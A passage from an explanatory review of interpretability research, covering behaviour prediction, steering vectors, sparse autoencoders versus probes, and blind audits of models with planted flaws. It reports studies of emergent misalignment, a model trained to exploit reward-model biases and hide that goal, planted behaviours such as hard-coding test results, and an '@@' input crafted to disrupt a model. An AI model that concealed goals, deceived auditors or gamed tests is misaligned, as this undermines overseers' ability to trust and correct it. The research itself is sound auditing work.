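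For each task, Huang and colleagues started with an algorithm that earlier research had found in models. They used causal abstraction, with linear alignment maps, to locate the part of the activations that held the algorithm's key intermediate value (the country, in the cities task). They did this on familiar prompts, then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency sign or the language of the names.

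Their first method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model usually sees one example of a city and its country before the question, but a new prompt gives two examples, both from Suriname, and then asks about Osaka. The model answers "Japan". The researchers copy the part of the activations that should hold the country and insert it while the model processes an earlier prompt that it answered correctly, such as one about Lyon. If the answer changes from "France" to "Japan", the inserted part carried "Japan". They repeat this with other earlier prompts, and if nine out of ten give "Japan", the score is 0.9.

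Suppose the examples mislead the model and it answers "Suriname", but the inserted part still produces "Japan" in the earlier prompts. The answer can't have come through the usual mechanism, so the score is low and the method predicts a mistake.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the country from the same part of the activations, using only prompts the model got right. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence in its top choice to predict whether the model will answer correctly. For example, they predict a correct answer if the classifier gives Japan a probability of 0.95, and a mistake if it gives Japan 0.40 and China 0.35.

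They compared both methods with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, and with an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC on one changed version of each task, with the confidence column using the best of several confidence measures.

| Change to the prompts | Model's confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
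|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Cities: different examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 changed settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.63 after the currency sign changed, so it had probably learned something that merely accompanied correct answers. A test on familiar data alone would have missed this.

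The advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, and on familiar exam questions the model's confidence (0.81) slightly outperformed counterfactual simulation (0.785). Huang and colleagues point out that they could use only the mechanism for picking an option, because these questions cover subjects from algebra to international law. The method depends on someone having already found a suitable algorithm, which is a serious limitation for less tidy tasks. It also multiplies the computation needed, because the model has to run again for every earlier prompt.

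Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations predicted mistakes poorly, even though swapping them strongly affected the answer. The model probably computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. It can read a prompt properly and still go wrong at a later step, so a useful warning sign has to come from the step that fails.

### Whether the two studies conflict

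Li and colleagues predict which rule a model will follow on a whole class of inputs, without running it on any of them. Counterfactual simulation is closer to checking an answer than predicting one, because it needs the model's answer to the new prompt before it can estimate whether that answer is right.

Most of the findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues show that causal features usually predict behaviour better than other features when the prompts change, which allows for exceptions. But they also conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The English question study is evidence against this stronger claim, since Li and colleagues made fairly good forecasts from heads that the models apparently didn't need. However, backup parts of the models could have hidden the heads' role, and Huang and colleagues may not consider an AUROC of 0.76 reliable.

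Predicting behaviour from correlations requires many similar models to compare, which a developer with one very large model does not have. Li and colleagues could learn that a pattern accompanies a rule because they had many such models and could check their behaviour on the new inputs. Huang and colleagues needed only one model and a set of prompts it answered correctly. A causal explanation also gives some reason to expect the prediction to hold on new prompts, whereas a correlation across models may disappear when the training changes. The forecasts about parentheses did get worse when the training changed, falling from 0.85 to 0.73, but they remained well above chance.

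A faithful explanation can fail to predict behaviour when a new input activates a different mechanism. Predictions can also succeed when the explanation is unfaithful, if it picks out something that tends to accompany the behaviour. An explanation used for forecasting therefore has to pass a test on new inputs, whatever its score on interventions. Using an explanation to repair the model carries a different risk, since a developer who strengthened Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads to encourage nesting might get the opposite result.

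### Building an input that misleads the model

Researchers can also use a mechanism to work out which input should cause a mistake. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, after studying how the model breaks lines to fit a fixed width.

In the main example, earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters, and the current line has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the next word is "tin", the line reaches only 46 and the word fits. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to work out these lengths itself.

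Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve through its activations. Most of the curve lies in six dimensions. Certain attention heads rotate it so that the current count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this at different distances from the limit, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. Later features combine that estimate with the length of the likely next word.

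The researchers first tested this by replacing the stored count with the average activations for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also correctly inferred from the first such head they found that there had to be others, but both predictions were about the model's internals.

To predict the effect of a new input, researchers checked what else the counting heads attend to. At a line break, these heads normally attend to the previous line break. In files that record changes to computer code, they also attend to the marker "@@", where it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. As predicted, the heads attended to the marker, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

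Almost any odd insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few disrupted this prediction substantially, and most of those were related to code or to marks that separate pieces of text. Strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to be more disruptive. "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

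This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can predict behaviour, because anyone can type in the altered prompt and check the result without seeing the internals. It is also a small, favourable case, since the model breaks lines very consistently, lengths are easy to measure, and most of the evidence about disruption comes from variations on one prompt. The researchers knew from the mechanism where to look for a weakness, which is roughly what Amodei hopes to do for jailbreaks, but it didn't give them a list of every string that would work. They found several of the other disruptive strings only by trying them.

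### Whether explanations help people predict

In the studies by Li and Huang, a fixed procedure turned the internal evidence into a prediction. Neither study tested simulatability, which is whether a person can predict the model's behaviour from an explanation.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an influential test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In one version, people studied a model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers to new inputs. In another, they saw an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of that input. In the first version, Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the ones people had to predict, because an explanation of a test input can give away the model's answer. They also balanced the inputs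 between cases the model got right and wrong. Otherwise, people could have scored well by solving the problem themselves and assuming the model would agree.

"Evaluating Explainable AI" tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict how models behave on text and tables of data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, helped people predict a model that classified rows of a table. Another method, which showed similar past cases, helped them predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

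These were small classifiers, and the explanations were not circuits or attribution graphs, so the results don't establish whether today's methods would help people predict behaviour. They do show why researchers have to measure whether an explanation helps. The explanation utility proposed by Barez and colleagues relies on the same kind of comparison. This test would be particularly hard for an attribution graph, because the graph describes one prompt and people would have to work out which parts apply to the next one.

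### A competition to predict fragile answers

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, launched in 2026, tries to test predictions on much harder problems and larger models. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving entrants a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. Entrants have to predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change.

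For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a line inside it. The organisers replaced the given lengths with variables and wrote a short program that calculates the right answer for any suitable values. They can then create many versions and see how often the model fails. They label the original answer fragile if the model gets most versions wrong, and robust otherwise. An answer would count as robust even if the model failed on 40% of the versions, although the organisers plan to leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

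The plan is to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for the final test. Pairing the test problems with at least eight models gives about 240 test cases. An entrant's score is the share of cases they classify correctly. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error for 240 independent cases would be about plus or minus six percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each problem appears with several models.

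Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. A probe that read the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results varied by several points between splits of the data, so the gap between them is uncertain, but more elaborate methods clearly need to beat the confidence classifier.

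On the website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the organisers invite entrants to find out which AI "truly understands the problem", but the task measures something narrower. The rules let entrants use token probabilities and other signals that require no knowledge of the mechanism, so someone could win without explaining how any model solves a problem. The organisers will require ranked teams to describe their methods, which should make it possible to compare the mechanistic entries with the rest. They plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

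## Changing behaviour through internals, compared with simpler methods

Developers can already change a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt or training it further, so changing its activations is worth doing only if it works better or does something these methods can't.

### Adding a direction to the activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make some trait or topic stronger or weaker in what it writes. The simplest recipe, difference in means, needs a set of texts that have the trait and a set that don't. Researchers run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

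v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

While the model answers a new prompt, they add a multiple of this vector at the same layer and let the later layers run as usual:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the trait is flattery. Two flattering answers have activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2). Two blunt answers have activations (2, −3) and (4, −1), which average (3, −2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

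On a new prompt, the activation is (2, 1). Multiplying it by v, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a flattery score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 5, the activation becomes (5, 5) and the score rises to 7. With α = −2, it becomes (0.8, −0.6) and the score falls to 0. The same vector can therefore detect a trait and steer it. In 2025 Anthropic called directions that represent character traits "persona vectors".

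The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the flattering answers were also longer, adding v might make the model more long-winded too.

Researchers can also take the vector from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), using the decoder's row for a single feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the feature's strength z with a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reproduce. Everything else cancels out, which leaves

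new activation = old activation + (α − z) × (the feature's row)

To raise a "baseball" feature from 3 to 100, researchers add 97 times the feature's decoder row to the model's activations. The SAE's reconstruction error cancels out, so a poor reconstruction does no direct damage. The method still depends on finding a feature whose effect matches its label.

### A villain in the activations

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

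Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and tested it on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour. After training on incorrect car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more bad behaviour than cartoonishly wrong advice.

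To find out what the training had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They calculated how much each feature's average activation on the test prompts had risen. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one's vector to the original GPT-4o, adjusting the vector's strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

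The most powerful feature ranked tenth by increase, so the feature that changes most is not necessarily the most influential. In ordinary text, this tenth feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

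Adding the toxic persona vector made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers had selected the ten features for their effect when added, so the result of subtracting this one is better evidence that it matters.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. A malicious character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers, and its chain of thought then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

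This account is plausible, but some results don't fit it neatly. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of how the features lead to behaviour, and that going further may require analysing circuits.

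The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, its activation rose substantially at 5% bad data, when the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

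However, the researchers knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they had prompts that easily produced it and a grader that could detect it. To remove some of this help, they ranked features on the fine-tuning data without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came within the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise them as a danger.

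Wang and colleagues also tried simply training the model again on good examples. They trained the model that had learned to write insecure code for 35 steps on secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Developers can repair a model this way without knowing about the toxic persona feature. After 180 steps, though, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to be better at stopping misbehaviour from spreading than at undoing the specific behaviour the model was first trained on.

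*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the approach to finding the training data responsible. The researchers start with the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each field, then choose among them by hand, giving priority to features whose labels mention things like harmful content, deception or mockery. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it could discard an important feature with a harmless-sounding label.

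### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The OpenAI study did not compare steering with a well-written prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, most methods that needed training data got 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't.

In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

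score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a model that talks at length about baseball but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. For each concept, they used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it.

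They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
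| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored about 0.24 on both. Increasing the strength of any of the steering methods made the model follow its instructions less well.

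Not every method that changes activations did poorly. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning, works by editing activations, and ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model. Both learn their edits from examples of the wanted output, while the weak methods in the table use directions that researchers found in other ways and then hoped would steer the model. But another method that learned its vector from such examples had the lowest steering score of all, averaging only 0.026.

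A classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914 on detection, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from the vocabulary. A method can therefore score high on detection, as the simple ones did, without revealing much about what the model is computing.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to their labels, which were written by a language model and tended to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Using the labelled texts to choose features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

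### How far better labels help

In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal. They relabelled the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's words on which it was active, then looked for a tag that appeared on the posts where the feature was active. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". They discarded tags with too few posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

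With these labels, SAE steering did about as well in several forums as LoRA did in AxBench, but still worse than prompting. Dropping the filter for effects on output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from matching features to the right labels.

This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA favours SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with their simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. They also tested only the best matches, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour to change, and the SAE may not have a feature for it. They say that they differed from AxBench by tuning the strength separately for each feature, but Wu and colleagues also describe tuning it for each concept.

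Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting may be an unfair standard, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The unfairness matters when testing how well an SAE has captured a concept, but for a developer who wants a different answer, prompting is the obvious alternative. Steering might still be useful where prompts fail, such as against users who try to override the developer's instructions, but neither study tested this. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for production.

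### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

SAEs might still be useful for reading a model's internals. An ordinary probe can use any combination of the numbers in an activation, so it may rely on a chance pattern in its training data. A probe that uses only a few recognisable features should, in theory, be less likely to do this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They compared probes that used up to 128 SAE features with five standard methods that used the activations directly. They ran the comparison under ordinary conditions and under four in which they expected the SAEs to help: little training data, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

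Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best result would favour SAEs, since one of them might do well by luck. Where they could, the researchers instead used a "quiver of arrows" test. They imagined someone who picks whichever method does best on a validation set and then uses it on the test set. If SAEs are a useful addition, this person should do better on the test set when SAEs are among the options.

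In ordinary conditions, the SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option made the average result slightly worse. It brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced, however severe the shortage or imbalance. The validation set would be misleading when labels were wrong or test data was unfamiliar, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Logistic regression did better in both cases.

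An SAE feature labelled "living room" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English data but didn't show that the feature would fail in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why earlier research had found a small advantage for SAEs. When SAE probes and standard probes both read only the last token of a text, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could too.

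*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. For example, one SAE feature revealed that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, and another showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, but ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems. One result that did hold up was that the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled grammar sentences.

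Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

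### When steering works for the wrong reason

A steering experiment can succeed even if researchers are wrong about what they changed. In the flattery example, suppose that in the model's later layers, only the first number affects flattery and the second is used for something else. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) raises the first number by 3, so the model flatters more. The researchers might conclude that (0.6, 0.8) is the model's flattery direction, when it is actually (1, 0). Adding any vector with a positive first number would also have increased flattery, and the 4 units added to the second number may have disturbed something unrelated.

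Real activations have thousands of numbers, so many more directions would work. The researchers also chose the strength themselves, so the model might never reach an activation like (5, 5) on its own. The strong interventions used to test attribution graphs raise the same doubt.

Failure to steer a model is also hard to interpret. In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than an SAE feature with a dubious label. A direction may distinguish two sets of texts even if the later layers don't respond to it.

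*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a further doubt about whether SAE features are the model's own concepts. In a test on artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs with some components fixed at random values matched fully trained SAEs on measures of interpretability. If people can also label the features of a partly random SAE, a convincing label is poor evidence that a trained SAE has learned the concepts the model uses.

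Jørgensen and Hansen make a reasonable case that steering still provides some evidence. Labels based on one dataset can reflect quirks of that dataset, as "living room" partly did. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" reliably makes the model write about baseball, the label is right about at least one thing the feature can cause. This doesn't show what leads the model to write about baseball when nobody intervenes.

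### Whether the tests were fair

Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected to the lessons the DeepMind team drew. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect that. He thought the results were a setback for interpretability in general more than for SAEs, because a probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything either.

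Another commenter pointed out that the SAE started at a disadvantage. Its features are calculated from the activations with some loss, so a probe on the features has less information than one on the activations. The probe on the features could do better only if they helped it learn a simpler rule that held up better on new data. The model's own concept might also differ slightly from "harmful intent" as the labellers understood it, and an SAE that captured the model's version correctly would then score worse. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

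A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision also rested on other evidence. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many defects of their own, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. The researcher argued that useful applications should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. A small shortfall would have been acceptable, but the gap was large, which suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

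The best remaining argument for SAEs may be that they can find concepts nobody has specified, whereas a probe or a difference in means requires someone to name the concept first. Wang and colleagues say that an SAE gave them hypotheses to test straight away and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. Members of the DeepMind team agreed that SAEs can help generate hypotheses, but one of them questioned whether they do so better than methods that need no access to a model's internals, which also don't require training an SAE.

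Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He was more interested in cases where people know the problem but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that tells people the correct answer and a model that tells them what they believe to be correct give the same answer whenever the people are right. If overseers can't tell when people are wrong, they have no labelled examples to train a probe on.

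Marks's own evidence came from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues found and removed the gender features without any data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks said this lowered his confidence that the method would succeed on harder problems, although he still thought the argument for it was sound. Another commenter doubted that people would often lack the data they needed, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

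### Measurable tasks or complete understanding

The disagreement over SAEs grew into one about the aims of the field. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, the field's ambitious programme, into three steps: splitting a network into parts, working out what each part does, and testing those descriptions. A more complete result could reveal more about behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

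At the end of 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from this goal. Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should choose a task with a measurable result and a clear connection to safety. The team's written statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail. Its leading example is Anthropic's pre-release safety test of a Claude model, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

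The team's main reason was its experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would let people do. The team felt it had learned far more from tests like the one on harmful intent, because these could show that an idea was wrong.

Nanda once hoped for much more, but according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In its more cautious written statement, the team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and doesn't ask others to stop.

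Critics of pragmatic interpretability fear that it gives up what made the field distinctive. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum comment, argues that complete understanding could guarantee, for example, that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. The commenter could not see how the pragmatic programme would do more than strengthen existing safety methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging them by a chosen performance measure, and calls the approach "quietly broken".

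Others argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and that a demand for results within ten years might have put them off. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives modern examples of understanding that later proved useful, such as the discovery of a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence like A B C A B. This discovery helped researchers design better versions of a different kind of language model. The example supports open-ended research, but it is about making models more capable, and it came from understanding one small circuit rather than a whole network.

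Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many of these together could greatly reduce the risks from AI. Marks objects to the probing tests, but he also doubts that exhaustive detail is necessary. He expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

The results of these comparisons depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. If a prompt or a probe can already do the task, the test will favour the simple method and can't show whether a deeper explanation would help with something harder. One DeepMind researcher thought that methods without access to the internals can answer many of today's questions about why a model did something, but that this may not last as models change. He therefore still thought interpretability was worth pursuing, as long as researchers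 get excited only when it solves a problem that strong simple methods can't.

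## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

In most comparisons between simple and complex methods, researchers knew in advance which concept or behaviour they were looking for, but someone checking a new model for hidden problems doesn't. A blind audit, also called an auditing game, recreates that situation. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can score the result.

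In an ordinary audit, no one knows beforehand what flaws the model has. If auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. When researchers plant a flaw, they can tell whether auditors missed it and compare how auditors do with different tools. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism.

Auditors may use any method to find the planted flaw, including talking to the model. Their success is therefore evidence that interpretability helps only if auditors do worse without interpretability tools.

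### A model trained to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their model to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training as a cheap substitute for human judges. If a reward model overrates some odd feature, the chatbot can raise its scores by adding that feature, even when people like the answers less.

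*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Anthropic team built the model. The team first trained it on made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained the model to act on these biases, leaving some out, and to hide that it was doing so. The model also came to exploit the omitted biases more often, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

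Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the hidden goal. Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and auditors could also get clues from the model's outputs without looking inside it. One technique, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another, which has it continue a text that describes an assistant's strange behaviour and is about to give the cause, did so in 11.4%. At 11.4%, an auditor who takes 20 samples has a 91% chance of at least one revealing answer, while at 1.2% the same chance requires about 200 samples.

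Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with a somewhat different training recipe. After they trained it to resist hostile questioning, both techniques essentially stopped working in 100 attempts each. That isn't much of a change for the weaker technique, which had a success rate of 1.2% before and so had a 30% chance of failing all 100 times. But the stronger technique, at its earlier rate of 11.4%, would almost certainly have produced some successes.

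They then examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias, and also on the made-up documents. In the original Llama model, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual meaning would have been unlikely to lead an auditor to the hidden goal. The researchers already knew the goal, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. Marks and colleagues had given their own interpretability audit an advantage by also training its SAE on the made-up documents.

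### Tracing the planted goal

Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers used attribution graphs to study the original model. They trained a 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder on ordinary text and the made-up documents, but not on conversations. In those texts, one feature was active almost only at mentions of the biases or the fictional study that had supposedly discovered them.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one. That prompt asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the unformatted prompts. The researchers concluded that training had tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant, whatever the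 topic.

A feature that is active in every conversation can't by itself explain why the model recommends chocolate in one and voting in another. In the graphs, the bias features combined with features for the topic, such as poetry or law, to promote the habit that matched that topic. To test this, the researchers suppressed the bias features.

| Unrequested addition | Trained directly? | Normal rate | Rate with bias features suppressed |
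|---|---|---|---|
| A closing verse about the poem it has just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to report crimes to the police, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate habit worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but the path through the bias features was weaker than the paths through features that are active in any recipe, such as those for herbs. The researchers think that training the model directly on this bias created a fixed habit alongside the general goal. Pushing the bias features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weaker path did affect the answer. But a developer who found and removed the goal might leave some of the directly trained habits behind.

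These experiments are good evidence about how the planted goal influenced the answers. They are much weaker evidence about whether the method would have found that goal, because the researchers knew which concept to look for.

### Handing the audit to AI agents

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore replaced human auditors with agents, which are language models that choose and run tools over many steps.

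One agent played the same game as the four teams. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, and it found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

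Another agent held hundreds of conversations with models that had planted behaviours and got them to show 7 of the 10 behaviours, though a person still had to review the many transcripts it flagged. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers described. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

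### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

To see whether internal tools help in general, researchers need many different flawed models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

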